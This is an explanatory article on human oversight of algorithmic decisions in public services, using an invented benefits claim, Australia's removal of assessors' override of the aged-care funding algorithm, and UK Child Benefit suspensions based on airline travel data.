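# Human-in-the-loop design and opaque algorithms in connected public services

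## What human-in-the-loop means in connected public services

A human in the loop is a person who must act on a case before its outcome takes effect. In public administration, the phrase usually describes a caseworker who reads software output, such as a flag on a benefit claim or a risk score for a family, and then approves or rejects it. Software now does much of the work on benefits, care and child protection cases. Many people worry that they cannot find out why it produced a result or challenge that result, and governments usually answer that a person is still involved in the decision.

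Much of this software runs inside connected public services. The Government of British Columbia uses that term broadly, for services that bring programs, data and digital tools together across governments and service providers to make the services easier to use. For questions about decisions, it is more useful to define a connected public service narrowly, as one that draws on records from several public bodies, or from banks and carriers such as airlines, to decide or act on a case. Joining records spares people from taking the same payslip to three offices. But it also means that a mistake in one office's file can stop a payment from another office, whose staff didn't make the mistake and may not know how to find it.

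An automated decision is an outcome for a person that software produces with no meaningful human involvement. Decision support is software that gives information, a score or a recommendation to a person who can decide otherwise. European data-protection law treats the two differently, but it can be difficult to tell whether human involvement is meaningful. It is meaningful when the person has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and including a person on a process chart does not show that they have these. The critique *Humanwashing* (2026) describes the human in the loop as one of AI developers' most popular responses to public concern, and complains that few people examine what the oversight consists of. It attributes part of the problem to the metaphor, because people confuse a loop through which information passes with a process of control. For example, a caseworker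 who only receives a copy of every refusal is informed of the decisions but has no control over them.

### An invented claim, step by step

Suppose Lena loses half her hours at work in March and applies online for income support. The benefits office's software fetches her wages from the tax authority, the names of everyone at her address from the population register, and her balance from her bank. It then runs a data match, comparing records from different sources to find people whose entries conflict. Two entries conflict with Lena's form. The tax file still shows wages from a second job she left in January, because the employer reported her departure late. The register still lists her brother, who moved out last summer, so the software adds his salary to her household's income.

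A statistical model turns these conflicts and other details of the claim into a risk score of 81 out of 100. The office's rule is to refuse any claim that scores above 70, so the system marks the claim as refused. It then sends the letter, stops the advance that Lena has been drawing since she applied, and passes a flag to the housing office, whose own software will use it.

An official could step in at any of these points. Before the fetch, someone could ask whether the office needs Lena's bank balance. At the match, a clerk could ring the employer and learn that the job ended. At the score, a caseworker could look up which entries pushed it to 81. At the decision, the caseworker could grant the claim despite the score, and just before the action, someone could hold the letter and keep the advance running until Lena has answered. Earlier checks take less work. The clerk can clear up the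 second job with one phone call, while a caseworker who sees only "81, high risk" has to work backwards to find out about the second job.

The statement "a person makes the decision" can therefore be true and still mislead. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The distinction matters because Lena's office could require a caseworker to sign every refusal but still let the software stop her advance "pending review". Lena would then lose her money on the day of the match, weeks before a caseworker signed the refusal.

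Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make the same point with a car. A driver may have to confirm each lane change, may only be able to overrule the choice of route, and cannot intervene in emergency braking. Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which process is meant. A claim that a benefits system has a human in the loop is likewise incomplete unless it specifies the step.

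### Approving, watching and setting the rules

Baum and Laux sort human roles by cause and effect. A person in the loop works as a gate, because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. In Lena's office, a caseworker must press "approve" before a refusal can be sent. A person on the loop works as a switch. The process runs by default, but the person can stop or change it, like a supervisor who watches the day's refusals on a screen and can pull one out before the letters go at midnight.

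The manager who set the threshold at 70 and reads the monthly totals is further removed from individual decisions. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists "human in command" beside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop models, and the label roughly fits this manager. Baum and Laux treat the manager's two tasks as separate modes of control, because setting limits beforehand shapes what the system may do, while reviewing results afterwards is a reaction to what it did. Both tasks change what happens to people who apply after Lena, but neither can save her claim. A delayed review can still reach her case in time if the office holds each day's refusals in a batch and releases them only after someone has gone through them.

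Baum and Laux resist ranking the gate above the switch, because an official who must click on every case and does so without thinking is in the loop but oversees nothing, while a watcher with a real capacity to step in may protect people better. That seems right about the official, but a gate at least guarantees that somebody opens each file, whereas the watcher still has to find Lena's. In an office that refuses two thousand claims a night, the supervisor will read only a handful. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when an office checks only a sample, the reviewers arrive after the decisions have taken effect, and errors in the cases outside the sample may go unnoticed.

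Some designs require human review only for decisions where a mistake would do harm. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed model for allocating humanitarian aid, allows the system to queue cases for human review but not to reject anyone on its own. Applied to benefits, this rule would let software pay the easy claims but require a person for every refusal. Waiting for review can still do harm. If Lena spends six weeks in the queue without money, she cannot pay the rent, even though nobody has rejected her.

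### From support to replacement

Engineers who study how people work with machines faced this problem long before public offices did. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-level scale of automation, building on a list Sheridan helped draw up in the 1970s. The table restates each level and applies it to the refusal of Lena's claim.

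| Level | What the computer does | At Lena's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A caseworker reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | The screen lists each outcome the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | The screen shows "refuse" and "ask for evidence" |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The screen recommends "refuse" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The letter goes once the caseworker clicks |
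| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The letter goes at midnight unless someone stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes and the caseworker gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The caseworker finds out on opening the file |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The caseworker hears only of cases the software marks as unusual |
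| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No caseworker ever sees the claim |

"Support" and "replace" are the two ends of this range, and most public systems sit at several points between them. Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and each stage can have its own level. Lena's office could fetch and score at level 10, refuse at level 5 and stop payments at level 7. An agency that quotes only the level 5 makes its system look less automated than it is.

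The even numbering also obscures a change that matters a great deal to Lena, which Baum and Laux locate between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 nothing happens to her until somebody acts, whereas at level 6 she loses her claim unless somebody acts. When half the staff are off sick, an office at level 5 builds up a backlog, while the same office at level 6 sends out refusals that no staff member has read.

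Staff habits can move a system along the scale without any change to the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Staff may also follow the machine mainly when it agrees with what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. If a caseworker accepts every "refuse" at level 4 because it came from the computer, the recommendation has become the decision. The EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it ran on its own and oversee it accordingly. This presumption is demanding, since every agency with a scoring tool describes it as advice, but it puts the burden of proof on the agency, which holds the records.

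### Sources of opacity

A black box is a system whose reasons are hidden from the people who use it or are subject to it. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, separates two senses of the term. In the technical sense, the model itself is hard to interpret. It learns from past cases which features go with which outcome and how much weight each deserves, and a large model may combine so many weights that even its builders cannot trace why Lena scored 81. In the proprietary sense, somebody could explain the score, but a vendor keeps the explanation secret to protect its trade secrets. Public offices create the same effect when they keep a rule secret because they fear claimants would game it.

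Complexity and secrecy need different remedies. Lena would learn nothing from a published neural network with millions of weights, and replacing it with a short table of points would not help her if the office kept the table secret. Busuioc wants public bodies to prefer readable models to both kinds of black box. The usual alternative is to keep the complex model and add a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a given score. The EDPS sees value in such tools but warns that a neat explanation can make staff trust a faulty output more.

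Bad records can make a decision opaque even when the model is readable and its formula is published. Lena's caseworker sees a field called "household income" and cannot tell that part of it comes from a register entry that has been out of date since last summer. Darapaneni and colleagues argue for an auditable chain, which they call decision–action lineage, that links the source data to the inference, recommendation, decision, action and effects. Without one, nobody in the benefits office can say which entry is wrong or which authority could correct it. This is the source of opacity that connected services make worse, because every added record brings in another office's habits and delays.

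Errors can also feed back into the data a system uses. Busuioc describes how a wrong prediction that a district has high crime leads to more patrols, then more arrests, and then new data that seem to confirm the prediction. Something similar could happen with Lena's flag. If the housing office opens an inquiry because of the flag, and the benefits office later retrieves the fact that she is under inquiry, her risk score rises because of its own earlier value.

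None of this requires artificial intelligence. Even a simple rule, such as "flag every claim whose declared income is more than a fifth below the tax figure", is a black box to both clerk and claimant if the clerk sees only the flag and the office tells claimants nothing. The EDPS therefore counts systems with fixed rules as automated decision-making, and one of its examples is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. Robodebt compared income data from the tax office with what people had reported to the social security agency, and often issued debt notices over discrepancies without adequate human checks.

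### When the person really decides

A place in the process is therefore not enough. Five conditions separate a person who decides from one who ratifies:

1. The person acts before the outcome takes effect.
2. The person sees evidence besides the machine's output.
3. The person has the authority to decide otherwise.
4. The person has the time and the skill to do so.
5. Nobody penalises the person for departing from the machine's output.

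This is a yardstick for comparing systems. No law or regulator sets it out in this form, and a system could fail it and still be lawful. It draws on the EDPS and two research papers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also ask whether stepping in is feasible, given the effort, the cost and how often it is needed. The agreement between these sources is weaker support than it looks, because the EDPS builds openly on Sterz and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors.

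The first condition is about timing. The EDPS regards the period before an output takes effect as critical, because a reviewer can still prevent the harm then. An appeal may get Lena her money back in June, but it won't undo the eviction notice she received in May.

Baum and Laux devised a test to distinguish two ways of thinking with a machine, and it is also useful for assessing the evidence a caseworker has. The test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. A caseworker who has a payslip, or who is talking to Lena on the phone, could do so. A caseworker who sees only the file that the matching software assembled will find that it supports the score, because both came from the same outdated entries.

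A person's authority over a system may exist in name only. Sterz and colleagues write of "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the system, as with a stop button that doesn't work. An override is a staff member's decision to depart from what the software recommends. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI likewise give no credit for a person who cannot in fact override the output. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in Britain, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

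A caseworker who must review ninety flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each. Skill is harder to supply than time, because the office often bought the software on the ground that it judges better than the staff. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony of asking operators to check a machine that was installed because it outperforms them. Training helps somewhat, and the EDPS recommends that it include real examples of the system's failures.

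The EDPS says that staff can exercise judgement only if they fear no consequences, explicit or implicit, for overriding. Management under Robodebt set performance targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. Smaller burdens can also discourage overrides, such as having to write a page of justification for each one when agreeing takes one click. Agencies can fairly reply that officials may override out of prejudice as well as insight, so it makes sense to ask them for reasons. Asking for reasons for both agreeing and overriding would meet that concern without favouring either choice.

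Counting how often staff disagree with the machine reveals little by itself about how well they oversee it. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. This could mean that the tool is excellent and the officers are attentive, or that the tool is mediocre and the officers have stopped reading. The conditions under which the officers work help to distinguish these possibilities, but they cannot show that the officers judge well. In this respect the yardstick is less demanding than the one Sterz and colleagues propose, since a caseworker who meets all five conditions may still be influenced by a dislike of Lena or a wish to go home.

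### The official, the claimant and the data

The control discussed so far belongs to the official. For Lena, the affected person about whom the office decides, control means contestability, the practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, answer them and have the outcome changed. This resembles the account of public accountability that Busuioc takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which moves from information to explanation to possible consequences. For Lena, it would mean finding out that her brother's register entry counted against her, sending proof that he has moved, and getting paid.

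An office can have either kind of control without the other. A caseworker with ample time and full authority might study Lena's file, refuse the claim and tell her nothing. All five conditions would hold, but Lena would be helpless. Software might instead refuse her claim with no human involvement, but with a letter that lists the two conflicting entries, an advance that continues, and a hearing with an official the same afternoon. That refusal would be an automated decision by the definitions above, but Lena would have far more control over it. An override is no substitute for such a hearing, because only the official can use it.

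How much the state monitors people is another separate matter. Intrusive monitoring means collecting and scanning personal data broadly or continuously, beyond what a particular service to the person needs. One office might ask the tax authority for a single figure on the day Lena applies and let software decide the claim alone. Another might scan her bank account every night and give each alert to a careful caseworker who meets all five conditions. The second office monitors her more, even though it automates less. Adding a reviewer there would not reduce the data the office collects, and one more person would see her spending.

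The two questions are related. Each extra source could add an outdated entry that counts against Lena, though it can also clear her, as a recent bank statement would have done by showing that the wages from the second job had stopped. However, Darapaneni and colleagues list data access and action rights as separate parts of what a system may do, so an office could let its software read Lena's balance but forbid it to stop her payment.

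## Removing the human override from Australian aged-care assessments

Since 1 November 2025, assessors in Australia's home-care system have had no legal power to replace an algorithm's result they think is wrong, even when they have the evidence, time and skill to judge the case. They interview older people who need help at home, for up to three hours in complex cases, and enter the answers into a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Algorithms then work out how much money each person gets and how soon.

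In Australia, a person gathers the facts and software determines the result, whereas Lena's benefits office had software gather the facts and a caseworker approve the result. The dispute is therefore about who decides and has little to do with how much data the state collects.

### From the interview to a funding class

The assessor works through structured questions about everyday tasks such as walking, bathing, cooking and managing money. The tool also includes 11 clinically validated tests for answers that need a closer look. The version the government trialled in 2023 had tests of mobility, cognition, depression and incontinence. Most interviews are in person, but officials told a Senate hearing that about 24 per cent happen by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields and use them later to write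 a support plan, but the algorithm does not process these notes.

Once the assessor finalises the form, the first algorithm puts the person in a funding class. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of papers released under freedom-of-information law, describes three layers. The first is what the person can do unaided, and the second is how well their existing help meets their needs. The third consists of "compounding factors", which make one case harder than another with the same abilities and help. Examples are poor eyesight, incontinence and whether a carer is available. This layer uses regression equations, which give each factor a weight and add up the results.

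The calculation has ten possible results. The person may be ineligible for ongoing home support, may qualify for the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or may enter one of eight classes of the main scheme, Support at Home. An April 2026 expert commentary in the Hindustan Times, *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, puts the yearly budget at A$10,731 in class 1 and A$78,106 in class 8. An error of one class raises or lowers a person's budget by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

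A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait. People in the urgent category always receive their full budget when the government allocates funding. Others may first get interim funding of 60 per cent of their budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). For someone in class 8, that is about A$46,900 instead of A$78,106, so an error in priority can do as much harm as an error in classification.

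The file then goes to an assessment delegate, the official with the legal power to approve services and set the class. The delegate checks the assessment and issues the decision, and the older person receives a notice with the support plan. Anyone unhappy with the class has 28 days to ask the department to review it.

### What changed on 1 November 2025

Under the old system, assessors had wide discretion. A small 2022 trial of the IAT, in which actors played older people, included an override, and early departmental guidance promised assessors one too, as Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Officials told the Senate that the government had decided, in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, to remove the override. But the department's papers show that in mid-October 2025, about two weeks before the new system began, staff were still deciding what to tell assessors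 about overrides.

The final guidance limits the override to cases where the assessor wants to recommend something other than ongoing home support, such as end-of-life care, a short restorative programme or a place in a residential home. For ongoing home support, the assessor must accept the algorithm's result. The department bases this on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which defines the criteria for each class. On its reading, a person who meets the criteria for class 5 belongs in class 5, and neither the assessor nor the delegate may choose another. When staff asked about First Nations people, the department said that assessors should consider culturally appropriate tests but can't override the outcome.

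The assessment software still has an override button. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026), in its 29 June edition, warns assessors that the software allows changes the Rules make unlawful, such as moving someone from class 5 to class 6, and tells delegates not to approve them. The manual does let assessors move one group from a Support at Home class to the basic programme: clients of an older disability programme, whose existing funding the government would cap if they took the larger package. This exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Rules allow only the calculated class.

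From 1 November the department also planned to monitor how often assessors used the button and to raise unusual patterns with their employers as part of contract management. It promised a supportive approach while everyone adjusted. But an assessor whose employer depends on that contract has some reason to avoid the button even when using it is lawful.

### Supplying inputs and deciding

At the Senate hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked what a delegate was for if the delegate could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. According to The Medical Republic, she said, "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm". The assessor vouches that the entries describe the person accurately, and the algorithm assigns the class from those entries.

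This gives assessors real influence. One who notices that a man cannot manage his own cooking, though he says he can, will enter a different answer from one who takes his word for it, and the answer may change his class. But assessors who supply inputs can affect the result only through facts that the form has a field for, and they cannot change how much each fact counts. Suppose a form records whether a carer lives in the home, but not that the carer is 84 and can no longer lift her husband. An assessor with the power to decide could give the couple more help for that reason. Without that power, the assessor can only mention it in the notes, which the algorithm does not use.

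Separating the two powers also tempts assessors to distort the record. An assessor who is sure that a woman needs class 6 can't say so openly, but could exaggerate her trouble with bathing and run the algorithm again. The woman might then get the right budget because of a false record. The department would also lose the evidence that its rules had put her in the wrong class, which an open override with a written reason would preserve. Nobody has shown how often assessors do this, and the unpublished weights would have made it hard to aim for a particular class.

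The funding class, which determines the budget, is in effect an automated decision. At least two people handle the file, but they cannot change the class. Human judgement does shape the entries that describe the person, as the department would point out. Officials at the hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged an outcome.

### Consistency and its critics

The government removed the override because it thought human discretion had made the old system unfair. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the hearing that people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved between 20 and 25 per cent of the old Home Care packages at level four, the highest, but up to 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had been given more money than they needed, and pointed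 to A$4 billion that had accumulated unspent.

Differences between local populations could explain part of that gap but are unlikely to explain all of it. Public money for home care is limited, so a generous assessor in one town leaves less for people in another. Applying one rule to everybody removes this source of luck, but any error in the rule then affects everyone with the same answers, and no assessor can correct it case by case. Consistency is much more valuable when the rule is roughly right, so the argument for a single rule depends on evidence of its accuracy.

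The department says it built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments, collected in a three-month trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data and approved them with limits, which appear in the department's papers. It considered whether the data were fit for building a classification that would run alongside human funding assessments. It did not examine the model, and it excluded from its scope whether the system could do without a human decision-maker. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding. The data were also thin in places. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants took the incontinence and depression tests, probably because few met the criteria. The department later revised the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25.

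More data of the same kind would still leave a gap in the tool's validation. The best way to validate a funding tool is to assess many people, see what care they turn out to need, and check whether that care serves them well. The Hindustan Times commentary found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Experts had instead estimated how much support a given set of answers called for, and experts disagree. Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, described her "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

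Much of the criticism came from people with fast-moving diseases. MND Australia, which represents people with motor neurone disease, wanted assessors to be able to override results that were clearly wrong, and cited geriatricians who doubted that the algorithm was clinically robust. A priority that fits someone's condition on the day of the interview may be badly out of date three months later. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Ageing Australia, a body for care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Such a collection can show that the rule fails in some kinds of case, but not how common the errors are.

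When a result looks wrong, the department tends to point to what the assessor entered. *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the independent MP Monique Ryan replied that this misses the point. She is right that it leaves assessors in an odd position, since they answer for the accuracy of a result they have no power to correct. Still, the department's explanation will be right in some cases, and the best fix then is to correct the entry.

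### Requests for review

Liao gives the fullest count of requests for review, reporting 989 between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. The monthly rate rose roughly tenfold, from 14 to 141. Publicity and the confusion of any large reform may explain some of the increase. The count may also include requests that don't concern the algorithm, because Pugh described an earlier total of about 800 as covering decisions made by assessment organisations in general.

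By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes add up to 541, and the account gives no outcome for the other 65 finalised requests.

| Measure | Calculation | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided on the merits | 132 of 224 | 59% |
| All finalised requests | 132 of 606 | 22% |
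| All requests made | 132 of 989 | 13%, with many still open |

The 59 per cent figure is the best measure of how often the department changed a decision when it considered whether that decision was right. That share is high, which is encouraging for people with a good case. The figures from the earlier hearing looked far less favourable, with 24 changes among 181 finalised reviews, but there was no breakdown, and those 181 may include many withdrawals.

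The 59 per cent is not the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review mostly believe they have received too little and so are more likely than others to have a faulty decision. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, fewer than 1 in 100 people assessed in those seven months asked for a review. A changed decision may also result more from a wrong entry or new medical evidence than from the algorithm.

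The true error rate could also be higher than the small number of requests suggests. People the algorithm placed too high have no reason to complain. Others may be too ill to object, or may not know which answers counted against them. A reviewer who applies the same section 81-10 might affirm a result because the calculation followed the Rules, even if the budget is too small for the person's needs. Only a study that independently assessed a random sample of people could estimate the error rate.

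### The Ombudsman and the precedent of Robodebt

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and asked for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. Others thought the inquiry too narrow. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) pointed out that the office was examining complaints about the system but not the algorithm.

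The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained to the public how entries lead to results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He also found that the trials and consultations the department cited concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that the department "did not, and may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. The officials who were still working out the override rules in mid-October 2025 would fit that description. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, citing the Guardian, reports that the department had also failed to check that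 all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed. This weakens the government's case, because the tool relies on the quality of its inputs, which depends on the people who supply them.

Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) recounts one complaint Anderson reported, from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Anderson did not test how accurate the algorithm's clinical results were. His findings concern law, explanation and supervision, and would stand even if the algorithm turned out to be fairly accurate.

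He measured the department against recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, the debt-recovery scheme that made many Australians wary of automated decisions. Robodebt spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then lost the job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had properly claimed benefits. The government then demanded repayment and left people to prove they owed nothing. The method was unlawful, and many of the debts did not exist.

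Opposition politicians and Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged-care advisory panel, have compared the IAT to Robodebt. The comparison is fair in that both systems gave officials a result they were poorly placed to question. But Robodebt inferred facts about people from records and got many of them wrong, whereas an IAT assessor talks to the person first. The legal problems are also nearly opposite. Robodebt departed from the law on how to calculate income, so an official who followed the law would have rejected its debts. The aged-care Rules bind assessors to the IAT's calculation, so better compliance with the law, which would have stopped Robodebt, can't restore their discretion.

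The royal commission had recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a way to seek review and get a plain-language explanation, and that the public have access to the business rules and algorithms. It had also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Anderson found that the department had complied with neither recommendation, and said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless it became more transparent. A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model".

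Both descriptions are accurate, in different senses of the term. A statistician can easily read a regression, so complexity does not make the model opaque. But the same official noted that the Rules set out only the first two layers and omit the equations of the third, so the department was keeping a readable formula from the public. The department gives assessors a script for explaining results. It lists the kinds of information taken into account and includes a statement that people with similar needs get the same funding, but it doesn't show an older person which answer put her in class 4. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

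### An escalation pathway or an override

Without waiting for the report, the opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore the override, with the Greens and Pocock as co-sponsors. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result that, in their clinical judgement, understated someone's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to seek a backdated reassessment. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026 with only the governing Labor party against it, as Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

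The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, had argued that the bill would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and lengthen waits by around five months. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. An override that mainly raises assessment results would certainly cost money, but the amount depends on how often assessors would use it, which nobody has measured for the present algorithm.

Rae offered another route on the day of the vote. A delegate who doubts a result could escalate the case to the System Governor, the department's secretary, who could use discretion. Rae expected this to help a small number of people whose needs the tool does not capture neatly. A separate change that had just taken effect, on 29 June, lets a delegate send a finalised assessment back to the assessor once to correct errors. The table lists these routes alongside the ordinary right of review and the Senate's bill.

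| Route | Who starts it | How the class can change | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for correction | Delegate | The assessor corrects entries and the algorithm runs again | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Review of the decision | Older person or registered supporter, within 28 days | The department varies the decision or sets it aside | In force |
| Escalation | Delegate | The System Governor uses discretion | Government expects a January 2027 start |
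| Override in the Senate's bill | Assessor | The assessor changes the result | Passed by the Senate only |

Accounts of the escalation pathway differ. Liao describes one that the government has already added, in which assessors can change the system's inputs but the algorithm still determines the outcome. In late November, Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* likewise mentioned a mechanism for complex needs that had begun in recent weeks. But the government announced a stronger review route on 16 October and expected it to start in January 2027. An interim version may be running within the existing Rules, while the one with real discretion is still to come. Head Topics is a news aggregator with loose wording, so the January date is a more reliable guide to when the stronger route will start.

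Even in its full form, the escalation pathway would differ from an override, which lets the assessor who visited the person at home change the result before the decision goes out. Under escalation, the delegate must first agree that the case is exceptional, and then an official who has never met the person decides. That official also runs the department that built the algorithm and manages the budget. Escalation does let a single office treat unusual cases alike, which protects the consistency the government wants, and it suits rare failures. But if the rule fails for whole groups of people, the office will either face a long queue or turn most of them away.

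Anderson doubted that the pathway was enough. He recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower process. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, which should report in the first half of 2027. In late November a Senate committee issued 19 recommendations, including an immediate law change to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. This suggests that the House of Representatives had not passed Ruston's bill.

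Restoring the override would give assessors the authority to decide otherwise, but that is only the third of the five conditions that separate deciding from ratifying. Assessors would still need time to use the override and some assurance that using it would not hurt their employers in contract reviews. The department could keep much of its consistency by publishing how often each organisation departs from the algorithm, and in which direction. If assessors everywhere moved people with the same disease to a higher class, that would be good evidence that the rule was wrong.

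### Computer-generated disability budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, may adopt a similar division of powers. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the scheme as moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after an assessment of the person's support needs, and notes that many people fear "robo-planning". An official would reportedly be able to accept the assessment or order a new one, but not change the budget.

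Ordering a new assessment is a wider power than returning a form for correction, because another assessor may notice something the first one missed. But both powers can change only the formula's inputs. If two careful assessors agree about a man's needs and the formula gives him too little to meet them, a third assessment won't help him.

In 2026 the NDIS budgets were still a plan, whereas the home-care algorithm was already setting people's funding. By the start of July, a Senate committee had received thousands of submissions on the government's NDIS bill but issued only an interim report, according to *Australia* (2026), a hostile account from the World Socialist Web Site. For now, the reported limit on officials is best treated as part of the proposed design. How similar the two schemes are will depend on whether the final law and its rules tie an official to the calculated sum as tightly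 as section 81-10 ties an assessor to a class.

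## UK Child Benefit: payments suspended on travel data before claimants were heard

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 claimants because airline data suggested they had left the country. It then wrote to ask them for proof that they still lived in the United Kingdom. About six in ten were eligible. Unlike the Australian assessors, HMRC's staff had the authority to decide a case either way. But they looked at claimants' evidence only after payments had stopped, so the dispute is mainly about the timing of the human decision.

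HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 a family gets £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. The claimant must normally live in the UK and be responsible for a child under 16 or a teenager still in school or approved training. HMRC checks this at the start but may then have no contact with the family until the child turns 16, and it relies on parents to report a move abroad. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million through fraud and error in 2024–25, or 2 per cent of its spending on the benefit, mostly because parents had not reported a change. Its older methods for finding claimants who had emigrated worked mainly when the claimants had told another part of HMRC that they were leaving. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, gives the fullest account of the travel-data exercise in *HMRC’s use of travel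 data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

### From a flight record to a suspended payment

For the exercise, HMRC sent the Home Office, which controls the border, details such as claimants' names, dates of birth and addresses. The Home Office compared these with its travel records and sent back the claimants who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC did not search the travel records itself, as the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2025) explained in *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament.

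HMRC then ran quick early checks and dropped people who had died, who no longer received the benefit, who were already under another enquiry, or who worked abroad for the Crown. For everyone else, staff opened an enquiry, suspended the payment at once and sent a letter giving the claimant a month to provide evidence of residence. HMRC usually asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a doctor. Staff reviewed the evidence and then restored the benefit, asked for more evidence or ended the benefit. They also ended it for anyone who did not reply. A claimant could ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which HMRC reviews its own decision, and could appeal after that.

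### Why people at home looked absent

The travel data come mainly from Advance Passenger Information, the details that airlines must send the Home Office before an international flight. They record who intends to travel. If a parent cancels a trip the night before because a child is ill, the data may still show a departure. The UK does not collect border-control data when people leave, and its data on arrivals are not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the travel data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

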